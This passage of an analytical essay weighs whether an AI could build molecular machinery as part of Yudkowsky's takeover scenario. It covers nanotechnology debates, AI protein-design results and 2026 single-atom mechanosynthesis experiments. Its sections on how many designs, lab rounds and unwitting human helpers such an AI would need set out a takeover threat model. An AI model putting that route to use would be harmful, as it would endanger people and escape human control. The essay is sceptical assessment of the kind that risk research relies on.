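Richard Jones, a British physicist, makes a more careful case against Drexler's designs. In *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004), he accepts that they don't "fundamentally" contradict any physical laws, but he thinks ordinary engineering works badly at this scale. A submarine small enough to swim through a blood vessel would move as if through an extremely thick fluid, shake and flex constantly as molecules struck it, and probably stick to the first surface it touched. Cells use the same effects, relying on random motion to carry their molecules around and strong surface forces to help their parts assemble.

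In *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* (2008), Freitas and Merkle replied to a later article by Jones. They said the gears would sit inside sealed housings, away from anything that could jam them, and that diamond motors, unlike biological ones, wouldn't need random motion to run. They described the problems Jones raised as known research challenges rather than proof that the approach would fail.

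Jones had set out some of these problems in detail in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, on his blog Soft Machines. Three of them bear especially on whether the machines could work at all:

- **Surfaces.** Atoms on a bare surface often rearrange themselves, and some small diamond clusters end up with a coating like graphite. Freitas and Merkle answer that most tiny diamond crystals stay intact if other atoms, such as hydrogen, cap the loose bonds at the surface. A reader in the discussion *The hard limits of hard nanotech* gave the example of adamantane, a ten-carbon piece of diamond structure with a hydrogen coating, which survives melting at 270°C. That is reassuring about small, compact pieces. Drexler's gears have odder shapes and strained bonds.
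- **Friction.** Where Jones could compare the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* with detailed simulations, the estimates were much too low. Freitas and Merkle point to superlubricity, the nearly frictionless sliding of surfaces whose atoms don't line up, which experiments have demonstrated. But a factory packed with fast machinery would have an enormous area of sliding surface, so even slight friction could overheat it.
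- **Leaks.** The machinery needs an almost perfect vacuum, yet it also has to take in raw materials. Water or oxygen that got in could react with the working parts and ruin them. Sealed housings protect the gears but don't solve the problem of the intake.

Engineers usually deal with leaks by sorting the molecules several times, and *Nanosystems* includes sorters in series. If each stage lets through one unwanted molecule in a thousand, five independent stages let through one in 10¹⁵. The stages might not be independent, though, since a molecule similar enough to the right one to get past the first sorter may get past the rest. Jones notes that the pumps in cell membranes, which proponents cite as precedents, are flexible and far from perfectly selective.

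Jones asked for simulations of whole mechanisms in which the supports shake as well as the moving parts. In 2024 Drexler launched free software for designing atomically precise machines, according to Bayesian Investor's *Drexler's Nanotech Software* (2024). Better software can expose bad designs, but someone would still have to build a part to show that it works.

Congress had meanwhile asked for an independent assessment, which a National Research Council committee published as *A Matter of Size* (2006). The committee found that Drexler's arguments used accepted science, but that many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated. It concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It also warned that calculating that a structure would be stable doesn't show how to build it.

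The committee compared this kind of work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space rockets and with modern studies of space elevators. Rockets reached space within about half a century, and nobody has built a space elevator, so the comparison does little to help predict whether molecular factories will be built. The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* presents the review as encouragement to run experiments. That is fair, since the committee did recommend experiments, but it did not conclude that the factories would work.

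### Are cells already close to the limit?

Jones doubts that engineers could make life better suited to the Earth than what already exists. Evolution has had billions of years to adapt cells to physics at small scales, and he "would be very surprised if we can do better". Microbes compete fiercely to copy themselves, so an easy improvement should already have spread.

On some measures, cells are close to what physics allows. Erasing one bit of information requires at least *kT* × ln 2 of energy, or about 0.7 *kT* (the Landauer limit). Picking one amino acid out of twenty takes about 4.3 bits, so the minimum energy is about 3 *kT*. A cell uses roughly 80 *kT* to add each amino acid to a protein, which is within a factor of thirty of that minimum. This leaves some room for improvement, but not an enormous amount.

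Organisms have much more room for improvement on other measures. Crops typically store around 1 per cent of the sunlight that falls on them, while ordinary solar panels turn about 20 per cent into electricity. The comparison favours the panels because they don't have to grow themselves, but it shows that plants are far from the limit on capturing energy. The unusually fast strain of algae suggests that ordinary algae aren't at the limit on growth either, at least under good conditions. The Landauer limit doesn't apply to hardness, resistance to heat or the ability to make materials that no organism makes, so cells could be nearly perfect at copying information and still be poor at all of these.

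### Three claims of different strength

Ribosomes are programmable molecular machines, so some such machines are certainly possible. Engineers have also modified molecular machinery of this kind to do new things. The National Research Council describes a protein motor that its designers could stop by adding zinc and restart by removing it.

Molecular machines that are much better than present-day proteins at some chosen task are also very likely to be possible. Evolution did not select for most of the things engineers want, and it could reach new designs only through small useful steps. None of the objections gives a good reason to think that present-day proteins are the best possible machines for every purpose. This conclusion doesn't depend on building machines from diamond, since improved proteins or hybrids of protein and harder materials would count.

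Diamond-like machines that copy themselves in the open are much more doubtful. Yudkowsky and Soares write that systems like Drexler's could multiply using sunlight and air. But the factory Drexler worked out in most detail takes in a prepared solution of chemicals and keeps its machinery sealed. He told Smalley that it involved no "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots", and he later stressed the advantages of desktop factories over microscopic machines that copy themselves. A machine operating in the open would have to gather its own materials and withstand water, oxygen and dirt, while still making all its parts.

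Energy alone doesn't rule this out. A layer of diamond machinery a thousandth of a millimetre thick would weigh about 3.5 grams per square metre. Extracting that much carbon from carbon dioxide takes at least 115,000 joules, which full sunlight would supply in about twenty minutes at 10 per cent efficiency. Finding the carbon is harder, because each square metre would need all the carbon dioxide in about 17 cubic metres of air. Freitas calculated that such machines could multiply fast enough to black out the sky in under three days. Yudkowsky and Soares reject one of his assumptions about radiation damage and think the figure might be from three hours to thirty days.

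All these figures depend on a machine that can do the chemistry, and nobody has shown that one can exist. No known physical law rules it out, and the calculations in *Nanosystems* make it more credible than that fact alone would. But algae are much better evidence that improved algae are possible than that diamond machines could grow and reproduce as algae do.

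## From ordered proteins to a molecular factory

Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario starts with proteins because people can already order them. Once mixed in a beaker, the proteins are supposed to assemble themselves into a crude factory. That factory would build tougher machinery and eventually what he calls diamondoid bacteria, diamond-like machines that copy themselves using sunlight and air. The route is older than the argument about AI, since Drexler's 1981 proposal, as Freitas and Merkle recount it, also started from designed proteins.

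| Stage | What the AI must know | What counts as success | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design the proteins | Which chains of amino acids will take the right shape and do the job | Designs that work once somebody makes them | The real protein misfolds, or folds and does nothing useful |
| Have them made | What existing production methods can handle | Vials of correctly folded protein | Some proteins clump together or never form |
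| Combine them | How the parts will find one another | Parts that join in the intended arrangement | Parts stick to the wrong partners |
| Obtain a crude assembler | How to make parts move in step and follow instructions | A device that makes different products from different instructions | It jams, drifts or makes too many mistakes |
| Build stronger machines | Reactions that lead from protein to tougher materials | Tools that work without water and can make more tools | No workable series of reactions connects the two |

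AI has made most of its progress on design, but that progress is uneven across the several problems people call "protein folding", which differ greatly in difficulty.

### What AlphaFold 2 settled

The classic folding problem is to predict the shape of a natural protein from the order of the amino acids in its chain. Yudkowsky recalls early critics asking how even a superintelligence could solve it without planet-sized supercomputers. They had some mathematical support, because finding the lowest-energy fold for an arbitrary chain is NP-hard in simplified models. This means every known method can take impossibly long on some long chains.

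In November 2020 AlphaFold 2, a system from the AI company DeepMind, predicted most of the protein structures in a blind contest about as accurately as laboratories could measure them, using an ordinary amount of computing power. The hardness proofs mattered little because they concern the worst possible chains, and evolution favours chains that fold reliably. Yudkowsky was right about this. Anyone who argues that some other molecular problem is too hard for a superintelligence should check whether the proof covers the cases an engineer would choose.

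AlphaFold 2 didn't settle whether the rest of the scenario works. It learned from roughly 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over half a century, and it relied heavily on comparing each protein with its evolutionary relatives. Its output is mostly a still picture, with little information about how the protein moves or what reactions it speeds up. Yudkowsky's 2008 estimate of about a week started from when an AI could first solve the folding problem. Six years after AlphaFold 2, there is no molecular factory. This suggests that folding was never the main obstacle, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because he had in mind a general AI, while AlphaFold 2 only predicts protein structures.

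Models also still often fail at the harder problem of predicting how an antibody binds to its target. In Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3*, a test by a company in the field, the best open model in 2026 succeeded in 68.2 per cent of cases, compared with 60.9 per cent for AlphaFold 3.

### Designing a new shape

A designer works in the opposite direction, choosing a shape and then looking for a chain that folds into it. In one way this is easier than prediction, because many chains may fold into nearly the same shape and the designer can pick one that folds reliably. RFdiffusion, a widely used program, starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a plausible protein backbone remains. Another program then selects the amino acids.

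General-purpose AI models can now do some of this without such programs. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described models that design protein structures using reasoning and code. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives results from a benchmark for designing new proteins around a specified structural feature. In that benchmark, 43.7 per cent of the designs from OpenAI's latest internal model met the requirements, compared with 27.8 per cent of RFdiffusion's. The released version, GPT-6.2, did slightly worse than RFdiffusion.

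Those scores come from software, and according to the review *AI-Driven Enzyme Engineering*, many high-scoring structures collapse or misfold when the proteins are actually made.

### Binding

The best-measured ability is designing proteins that bind to a chosen target. In OpenAI's first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind five targets, while specialised programs supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (about 11 per cent) bound, with at least one success for every target. 凤凰网 compares this with the 19 per cent in the original RFdiffusion paper, but hit rates depend heavily on the choice of targets.

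The models did much better when they started from something that already worked. When they rewrote the three binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibodies), 128 of 182 new versions bound. For five therapeutic antibodies, 179 of 272 redesigned fragments still bound their targets. An AI designing an unprecedented machine would have fewer such starting points.

*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports higher hit rates from an Anthropic project in August 2026 that used another method. Claude models received a 16,000-word guide to designing binders, a list of 16 targets and a computing budget, and made every design decision themselves. Claude researched the targets, installed specialist design programs, ran them for 24 to 48 hours and delivered a ranked list. Two outside laboratories then made the proteins exactly as specified. On the 15 targets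 that gave usable measurements, 354 of 1,320 designs (27 per cent) bound. Of the designs that Claude had ranked first, 49 per cent bound. For one target, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 in an open competition.

Because Claude ran existing design programs and GPT-6.2 worked out the shapes itself, their hit rates don't show which is the better designer. But Shanehsazzadeh notes that early projects had to screen 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find binders, while tens are now often enough. The project is also good evidence that small designed proteins can usually be produced. One of the laboratories returned results for 1,296 of the designs, all single chains of 50 to 120 amino acids, and only 61 failed to form at all. A large machine with many chains would be harder to make.

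Someone designing a machine can shape both sides of every joint. Neither project had that advantage, because their targets were mostly natural proteins whose surfaces the designer had to accept. But every part of a machine also has to avoid binding to the parts it isn't meant to touch. *Proteina-Complexa*, a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, reports that when binders designed for 127 targets were tested against the whole set, there were intended matches for 115 targets and unintended ones for all 127. A beaker with 50 kinds of part contains 1,225 possible pairs, and nearly all of them must not bind.

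The bacterial ribosome is a good example for the proponents. In 1968 Peter Traub and Masayasu Nomura separated its smaller subunit into RNA and 21 or so proteins, then got them to reassemble in a test tube into a working subunit. So mixing parts in a vessel can produce a complicated machine. Freitas and Merkle describe how the parts assemble in stages, with each group of proteins folding the structure so that the next group can join. Evolution had a very long time to eliminate errors from that sequence, but a designer would have to get it right by calculation or testing.

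### Catalysis

A tool that builds things has to form bonds as well as hold parts. Enzymes do this by holding the reacting molecules in the transition state, a brief arrangement partway between ingredients and product. A positioning error much smaller than an atom can ruin the effect, so enzymes are considerably harder to design than binders.

The first computer-designed enzymes date from the 2000s. Designers calculated an ideal arrangement of a few chemical groups around the reaction's transition state, then searched natural proteins for one that could hold those groups in place. Benjamin Smith and Roberto Chica, in their section of the status report *Protein engineering*, say these enzymes had modest activity, partly because the software considered too few of the shapes a protein can take and partly because designers had oversimplified the reactions. Researchers then turned to directed evolution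 to get useful enzymes, making many variants, keeping the best and repeating. *Computational enzyme design by catalytic motif scaffolding* says that people often give too little weight to how slowly designed enzymes work before screening and evolution, and makes it a goal to design a good enzyme at the first attempt.

Designers have since got much closer to that. By 2025 Lauko and colleagues had designed enzymes that split certain bonds in a multi-step reaction, after checking that the active parts would stay in position throughout the cycle (described in *Protein design and RNA design*). Designed enzymes for another well-studied reaction, the retro-aldol, have reached efficiencies comparable to natural ones. In April 2026 *General Multimodal Protein Design Enables DNA-Encoding of Chemistry* introduced DISCO, a program that designs the chain and its shape together and doesn't need the user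 to specify how the active groups are arranged. Its enzymes carry out reactions unknown in nature that use carbenes, highly reactive carbon atoms with only two bonds. Drexler also considered carbenes for the tips of his diamond-building tools, so the result is more relevant to this scenario than most enzyme work.

The successes are still selective. *Bridging Algorithms and Biocatalysis*, a review from July 2026, reports that newly designed enzymes are generally still less efficient than natural ones, and that design works best for reactions chemists already understand in detail. In *Design-Evolution Synergy Enables New-to-Nature Enzyme Chemistry*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got designed proteins to insert nitrogen at chosen places in a molecule, a difficult reaction, but they used directed evolution to do it. Adding atoms to chosen spots on a growing solid would be even further from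 what the programs have learned. A superintelligence might not need directed evolution, but the current record gives little reason to assume that.

### Making the parts move together

The evidence is thinnest for machines that move under control. In 2022 Alexis Courbet and colleagues designed proteins that fitted together like an axle and a ring. The ring took up several positions around the axle, as intended, but only random thermal motion moved it, with no preferred direction. A motor also needs a source of energy that drives it in one direction.

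Researchers who build with DNA have had more success with controlled motion, because DNA strands pair by simple rules and fold into predictable shapes. In 2018 Enzo Kopperger and colleagues built a DNA arm 25 nanometres long on a flat DNA base and swung it with an electric field, changing its position within milliseconds. The arm could carry molecules tens of nanometres, but a computer outside the dish steered it, and it made no chemical bonds.

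The ribosome is the standard to beat. Freitas and Merkle called it in 2004 the only programmable positional assembler in existence. They count about 10,590 amino acids and RNA units in a bacterial ribosome, of 24 types. It adds 15 to 40 amino acids a second and gets about one in 2,000 wrong. At that error rate, a machine with 6,000 amino acids would contain three mistakes on average. Most wouldn't matter, since proteins tolerate many substitutions, but a designer would have to allow for them. A ribosome can't copy itself alone. Other machinery makes its RNA, and the ribosome needs 20 kinds of carrier to bring the amino acids and 20 kinds of enzyme to reload the carriers.

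Chemists have built a very simple artificial counterpart. In 2013 a team under David Leigh at the University of Manchester threaded a small ring onto a molecular track carrying three amino acids. The ring moved along the track and picked them up in order, taking about twelve hours for each, which is roughly a million times slower than a ribosome. The order was fixed when the chemists built the track, so a different product would need a different machine. Others have modified natural ribosomes. In 2015 Cédric Orelle and colleagues tied the two halves of a bacterial ribosome together, and bacteria could live using the joined ribosome. This allows one half to evolve new abilities without disturbing the cell's normal ribosomes, but the result is still a ribosome that makes proteins.

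Proponents can reply that the AI can use ribosomes instead of inventing a programmable assembler from nothing. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that it is "almost certainly possible for genomes to produce tiny actuators that can manipulate individual atoms". Cells also contain assembly lines of enzymes in which each station adds one piece to a molecule and passes it along, and Freitas and Merkle report that engineers have rearranged some of these lines. A given line usually makes only one product, but a crude assembler needn't be very general if it can make the parts of one better machine.

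This is a good reply about what is possible. It leaves open how many attempts the AI would need.

### How retries change the odds

Suppose the crude assembler has ten joints, and each design for a joint works 27 per cent of the time, like Claude's binders. If the AI orders one design for each joint, the chance that all ten work is

0.27¹⁰ ≈ 0.000002

or about one in 500,000. Suppose also that the AI can find out only whether the whole device works. It would then need around 500,000 complete attempts on average. But if it can test each joint separately and keep the ones that hold, it needs an average of 1 / 0.27, or 3.7, designs per joint. That comes to 37 designs for the whole device.

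Nobody knows whether the real figure for a joint would be 27 per cent, but the gap between 37 and 500,000 shows how much depends on getting a separate result for each joint. In the simplest version of the scenario, a person who doesn't know what they are doing mixes some vials, but the AI would learn very little from that alone. It would need someone to measure what had formed and report back, probably over several rounds, each taking time.

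The AI could save rounds by ordering many designs at once. With 30 designs for each joint, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.73³⁰, or 99.99 per cent, and the chance of finding a working design for all ten joints is about 99.9 per cent. These figures are too high because they treat failures as independent. For one of the 15 targets, all of Claude's designs failed to bind, which would be very unlikely if every design had a 27 per cent chance. Some joints are harder than others. If no design works for one joint in 15, the chance that all ten are solvable is (14/15)¹⁰, or about 50 per cent. An AI that met an unsolvable joint could still redesign the machine to avoid it.

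Better understanding can replace retries. If each joint a superintelligence designed had a 99 per cent chance of working, ten joints would all work at the first attempt 90 per cent of the time, but 100 joints would do so only 37 per cent of the time. Even a very good designer would therefore want some testing for a machine as complicated as a ribosome. People who expect a superintelligence to succeed with hardly any experiments are assuming that it could design binding, catalysis and motion far more accurately than is possible today.

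Retries also help only when success is possible and researchers can tell a near miss from a complete failure. The main worry about the last stage is that no protein may be able to carry out some necessary reaction, in which case every design will fail, however many are tried.

### Getting out of the water

Proteins normally work in water, and most lose their shape when they get too hot or dry, but the machinery in Drexler's factory needs a near-perfect vacuum. A protein machine that built diamond parts would therefore have to work in conditions that suit neither it nor the parts, or else shield the reaction from its surroundings.

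Critics say no known chemistry bridges this gap. Smalley's claim that enzyme-like assemblers need water was too strong even for enzymes. Aleksey Zaks and Alexander Klibanov showed in 1984 that a pancreatic enzyme keeps working in an almost water-free organic liquid at 100°C. A more careful version of the objection is harder to answer. Nobody has written out a series of reactions that starts with tools made of protein, uses only steps those tools could perform, and ends with a stiff machine that can make others.

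Yudkowsky and Soares answer that living things already use proteins to make bone and wood. They could have added diatoms, microscopic algae that grow intricate glass shells in cold water. These examples show that the proteins ribosomes make can build more than soft matter.

It doesn't show proteins placing atoms one at a time. In wood, enzymes make the building blocks of lignin and turn them into reactive forms, which then join largely at random. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves attribute the difference in strength between wood and diamond to how dense and regular the bonds are, and a molecular factory would have to supply that regular bonding. In bone, cells lay down a mesh of the protein collagen, and mineral crystals grow in and around it from dissolved calcium and phosphate. (The supplement mistakenly describes the minerals as forming the collagen.) The proteins influence where the crystals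 start and how large they get, but the rest is ordinary crystal growth. No known organism grows diamond in this way, and neither bone nor wood is a machine that makes further parts.

Softness is a separate problem, and probably a smaller one. As a material, a rigid protein is something like 200 times less stiff than diamond. The error that heat causes in the position of a tip varies with the inverse square root of stiffness, so if a diamond arm typically misses by 0.02 nanometres, a protein arm of the same shape will miss by

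0.02 × √200 ≈ 0.28 nanometres

which is more than the distance between neighbouring sites on a diamond surface. An engineer could make the arm thicker. Resistance to bending rises with the fourth power of thickness, so an arm of the same length but nearly four times as thick would be about as stiff as the diamond one.

Enzymes get their precision differently, by wrapping closely around the molecules they work on. This is hard to copy on a flat crystal, because each site looks like its neighbours and a protein can recognise only the edges and corners.

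The most promising answer for proponents is to get from proteins to diamond in smaller steps. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler expected protein machines to build a second generation of machines from more than proteins. The new materials might be tough, heavily linked polymers or minerals that can form in water. These machines could then work in drier and hotter conditions and build something harder again. This seems more plausible than going directly from a beaker of protein to diamond, and enzymes that handle carbenes may be an early sign of what the first steps could look like. But each step needs its own reactions, moving parts and testing, so making the steps easier means adding more of them. That makes a timetable of days or weeks harder to believe, unless the AI's designs nearly always work the first time.

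Proponents could also drop the claim that the AI would build with diamond. An AI with excellent protein machines that stayed in water would have a powerful technology without the step from wet to dry machinery, which is the least certain part of the scenario. It wouldn't have the dry machinery that Yudkowsky and Soares compare to a lawnmower going through grass, so proponents would need a separate argument that wet machinery was enough. Another way to avoid the step from wet to dry is to start in a vacuum, with instruments that can already move single atoms.

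## Laboratory attempts to build with single atoms

Physicists have moved individual atoms in vacuum chambers for more than 35 years, and a route to nanotechnology that starts there avoids proteins and water. For much of that time, they mostly slid loosely held atoms across a surface. Building a machine requires strong bonds in chosen places. A company in Ottawa first reported building carbon structures that way in 2026, and its largest pattern contains 18 carbon atoms.

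### How a microscope moves an atom

A scanning tunnelling microscope has a very sharp conducting tip that hovers less than a nanometre above a surface. When the operator applies a voltage, electrons cross the gap by a quantum effect called tunnelling. The current *I* depends steeply on the width of the gap, *d*:

*I* ∝ e^(−2κ*d*)

For a typical metal, κ is about 10 per nanometre, so moving the tip 0.1 nanometres closer to the surface makes the current about seven times larger. As the tip sweeps across the surface, the microscope raises and lowers it to keep the current constant. A computer turns those movements into a map that shows single atoms.

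To move an atom, the operator lowers the tip until it attracts the atom, drags the atom sideways and lifts the tip away. In 1990 Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM published a picture of the company's initials, which they had written this way with 35 xenon atoms on nickel. Xenon barely bonds to anything, so the atoms slid easily, but the nickel had to be extremely cold to keep them from drifting away.

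Covalent bonds are harder to control. Electrons from the tip can knock a chosen hydrogen atom off a silicon surface, and gas molecules then react at the bare spot. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) note in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* that researchers have made single-atom transistors this way. But the gas molecules arrive pointing in random directions, and so far the method gives exact placement for only a few elements, such as phosphorus and arsenic.

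In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues moved silicon atoms by force alone, using an atomic force microscope, which measures the force on its tip instead of a current. They pressed the tip gently against a chosen atom until it came loose, and they could also put an atom back into a hole. This was close to mechanosynthesis, but operators of such instruments rarely know how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged, and any contact with the surface can rearrange them.

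### The Nanofactory Collaboration

Freitas and Merkle founded the Nanofactory Collaboration in the early 2000s to build a molecular factory. Its members chose diamond-like parts because they thought systems made from DNA or other biological materials could never build products as strong, stiff and heat-resistant. *“Diamondoid bacteria” nanobots* (2023), an investigation by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, describes their plan. They would first place atoms on diamond mechanically, then assemble complicated structures under program control, then run many such operations in parallel, and finally build a factory that could copy itself. They expected to finish the first three steps by 2023 and to have nanofactories on the market by 2030.

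As far as titotal could tell, all the Collaboration's publications were theoretical. A typical paper simulated a tool that would place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool has to be bonded to the carbon it carries, and when it pulls back, that bond must break before the carbon's new bond to the surface does. In the simulation, a tool containing germanium failed to release the carbon four times out of five, and one containing silicon failed every time. In a later, more advanced simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe. The first paper also found that two of these tools would fuse if their tips met, which would be a problem in a factory that used many of them.

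Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the only experimental team. In 2004 he had criticised the scheme in detail, asking among other things how anyone would use one tiny tool to find another. The correspondence that followed led him to join. His project began in 2008, and after ten months of work on diamond his group had only a few blurred images.

Moriarty told titotal that diamond is hard to work with for mundane reasons. On silicon, an experimenter can repair a damaged tip by pushing it into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the experimenter has to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it and bring it back. Clean, flat silicon is also easy to prepare by heating it with a current, whereas a good diamond surface takes a lot of work. Without clear images, nobody could have told whether a carbon pair had landed in the right place. The group moved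 to silicon and had more success, including a tiny switch that the tip could flip mechanically.

### Forecasts for nanotechnology

In 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that Drexler had been suggesting a date of around 2015, and gave his own guess as "no later than 2010". Both dates passed without a molecular factory, as did the Collaboration's 2023 target.

In September 2023, titotal judged that research on diamond mechanosynthesis was "fairly dead" and guessed that nanofactories would take at least 60 years at the current rate of research, if they ever arrived. Moriarty, who was also doubtful, pointed out that 33 years after the xenon letters, nobody had used a scanning probe to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure.

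Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied that what mattered was whether a million superintelligences could do it within a few years, not how fast humans do research. He guessed about a 50 per cent chance that they could build some very powerful technology resembling a nanofactory, but only 5 per cent for one made of diamond-like material. He and titotal disagreed less about what is possible at all than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both thought it at least 95 per cent likely that some self-copying system more impressive than present-day microbes is possible, though titotal had no idea how much more impressive. On whether a self-copying factory made of diamond-like material is possible, Kokotajlo said perhaps 80 per cent and titotal said 0 to 10 per cent.

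### Work inside a company

The field was more active than it appeared. Damian Allis, a chemist who had worked on the theory, joined a firm called Nanofactory Corporation in 2008, according to his biography in *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, a post on his blog, Somewhereville. Canadian Bank Note Company, which prints banknotes and passports, bought the firm in 2017, and the firm became CBN Nano Technologies. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote recent papers from the company.

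The company's first step was to make tools that stand up on a surface. In 2025 Taleana Huff and colleagues deposited molecules made of a germanium atom with four short arms, each carrying an iodine atom. Three arms bond to silicon and the fourth points away from it, according to Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry*. Removing the fourth arm's iodine exposes a reactive carbon group that could give or receive a fragment of a molecule. Huff's team confirmed with a microscope and X-ray measurements that the molecules had attached as intended, but didn't yet build anything with them.

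Barrera and colleagues then dealt with the problem of the unknown tip by swapping the roles of tip and surface. Their probe is a silicon pyramid about a fifth of a millimetre tall. Heating it to 1,200°C leaves a clean, flat summit tens of nanometres across, where they build. The summit faces a silicon surface with tall molecules scattered over it. Each molecule has three legs, a rigid cage and a pair of carbon atoms on top with an iodine cap. When the pyramid passes over a molecule, the molecule acts as the sharp tip and produces an image of the summit. The operators can therefore see the atoms they are building on, and they know the structure of the tool because it is a molecule that chemists made.

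In their main test, the team removed the iodine cap, switched off the voltage and brought the molecule up to a chosen hydrogen atom on the summit. The hydrogen moved to the molecule in 27 of 28 trials, even though there is little heat to drive the transfer at 4.4 K (about −269°C). According to calculations, the energy barrier that holds the hydrogen on the silicon shrinks as the gap narrows and eventually disappears.

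### Placing carbon atoms

Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the same equipment at 4 K to add carbon. The summit starts with a coating of hydrogen, and each placement goes as follows:

1. Voltage pulses knock off two hydrogen atoms on either side of a trough in the silicon surface, leaving two silicon atoms with a free bond each.
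2. The operators move to another spot and raise the voltage until the tool loses its iodine cap.
3. They line up the tool with the midpoint between the free bonds and switch off the voltage.
4. They bring the two sides together, pull them apart and take an image. If nothing has changed, they go 0.05 nanometres deeper and try again.
5. When the image changes, they move to a fresh molecule and use it to inspect the result.

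According to the team's simulations, the outer carbon atom bonds to one of the silicon atoms. As the tool pulls back, the bond between its germanium atom and the carbon pair breaks. The pair stands upright for a moment, then tips over and bonds to the second silicon atom.

The team could also add a second pair to one already in place, making a chain of four carbon atoms that nobody had reported before. Building two such chains side by side takes four placements:

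| Placement | Successes | Rate | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93 per cent | 89–96 per cent |
| A second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97 per cent | 91–99 per cent |
| Extending one pair to four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92 per cent | 81–97 per cent |
| Extending the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84 per cent | 68–93 per cent |

Multiplying the four rates gives about a 70 per cent chance of completing both chains without a mistake. The largest pattern was an X made of nine separate pairs. The pairs stayed in place for days to weeks at 4 K.

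A microscope image doesn't identify atoms directly, so the team had to infer what it had made. The images match simulations of the proposed structure. MacLean, Savoie and colleagues also made carbon pairs another way, by using electrons to strip the hydrogen from small gas molecules on bare silicon (*Electron-Induced Formation of C₂ on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene*, 2026). This supports the interpretation well, although the same company did both sets of experiments.

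### Why the surface matters

The same tool was much less reliable on silicon without a hydrogen coating. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found that the tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the others, it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. These failures limited the team to about five operations in a row when building a particular structure.

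The team then designed a tool for removing silicon by replacing the germanium atom in the cage with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortening the legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 K and all 100 at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. They used it to cut an L-shaped hole by removing about ten atoms one after another. They also corrected a mistake by picking up a loose silicon atom left on the surface.

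A perfect record in 163 attempts is impressive, but it is still compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 2 per cent.

These results show that the Collaboration's calculations of tool designs were more useful than titotal thought, but that calculation alone didn't predict how reliable CBN's tool would be. In 2023 titotal described the calculations as useless for building a nanofactory until someone could image diamond properly. CBN's tool for placing carbon closely resembles the simulated ones, with a carbon pair bonded to germanium in a diamond-like cage, and it works on silicon. By the company's estimates, the bond that has to break and the bond that has to hold differ in strength by only about 1 per cent. The experiments showed that the right one usually breaks on a hydrogen-coated surface.

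### How much of the old argument this settles

*Mechanosynthesis*, a sympathetic article from Biostasis, rightly says that the 2026 results begin to show whether machines can reliably control reactions by position, outside the watery conditions of biology. Allis's biography overstates this when it says the results resolved a debate about feasibility that had lasted more than three decades. Smalley had warned Drexler that pushing molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, but CBN has now shown several cases in which the intended reaction usually occurs.

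Smalley also predicted that the list of reliable reactions would be very short, and so far it is. CBN's published reactions are removing hydrogen, removing silicon, placing a carbon pair on silicon, and adding one carbon pair to another. A self-copying factory would have to make its own tools, but CBN's chemists make theirs by ordinary methods, and each tool delivers a single carbon pair.

The work is on silicon, and all of Moriarty's practical difficulties with diamond remain. A tunnelling microscope also only works on surfaces that conduct electricity, which ordinary diamond doesn't. These problems matter less if the machines don't have to be diamond. Silicon is roughly seven times less stiff, so heat would make a silicon arm miss its target by about 0.05 nanometres, compared with 0.02 for a diamond arm of the same shape, but that is still well below the distance between neighbouring atoms.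 However, nobody has built a moving part from either material by placing its atoms one at a time.

On the Collaboration's own plan, CBN has completed a silicon version of the first stage and started on the second.

### From nine placements to a million

If each placement succeeds with probability *p*, and one failure spoils the product, the chance of making *n* placements in a row is *p*ⁿ. At CBN's rate for single pairs, nine placements all succeed with probability

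0.93⁹ ≈ 0.52

or about 52 per cent. For 100 placements the chance is about 1 in 1,400. For a million it is a decimal point followed by more than 31,000 zeros.

A builder would need a failure rate of about one in 1.4 million to have an even chance of placing a million parts without error. CBN's failure rate is about one in 14, so it would have to fall roughly 100,000-fold. A ribosome also falls far short of this standard, so a practical machine would have to tolerate some faults, as cells and Drexler's factory design do.

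Inspection and repair would change the calculation. Suppose the operators can notice and undo every failure, then try again with the same chance of success. Each part then takes 1 / 0.93, or about 1.08, attempts on average, and a million parts take about 1.08 million. CBN already inspects its work after every approach, which is part of what this requires.

The hard part is repairing the failures. At a 7 per cent failure rate, the builder would have to notice and repair all but about one failure in 100,000 to have an even chance of a perfect product. In 9 of the 351 attempts by Cowie and colleagues, the tool took a hydrogen atom from the surface instead of leaving its carbon. That looks repairable, since in 2017 Huff and colleagues reported a way to put single hydrogen atoms back onto silicon. A carbon pair bonded in the wrong arrangement is probably harder to fix, because bonds strong enough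 to be useful are also hard to break. In a solid object, later layers would also bury any mistake the operators missed.

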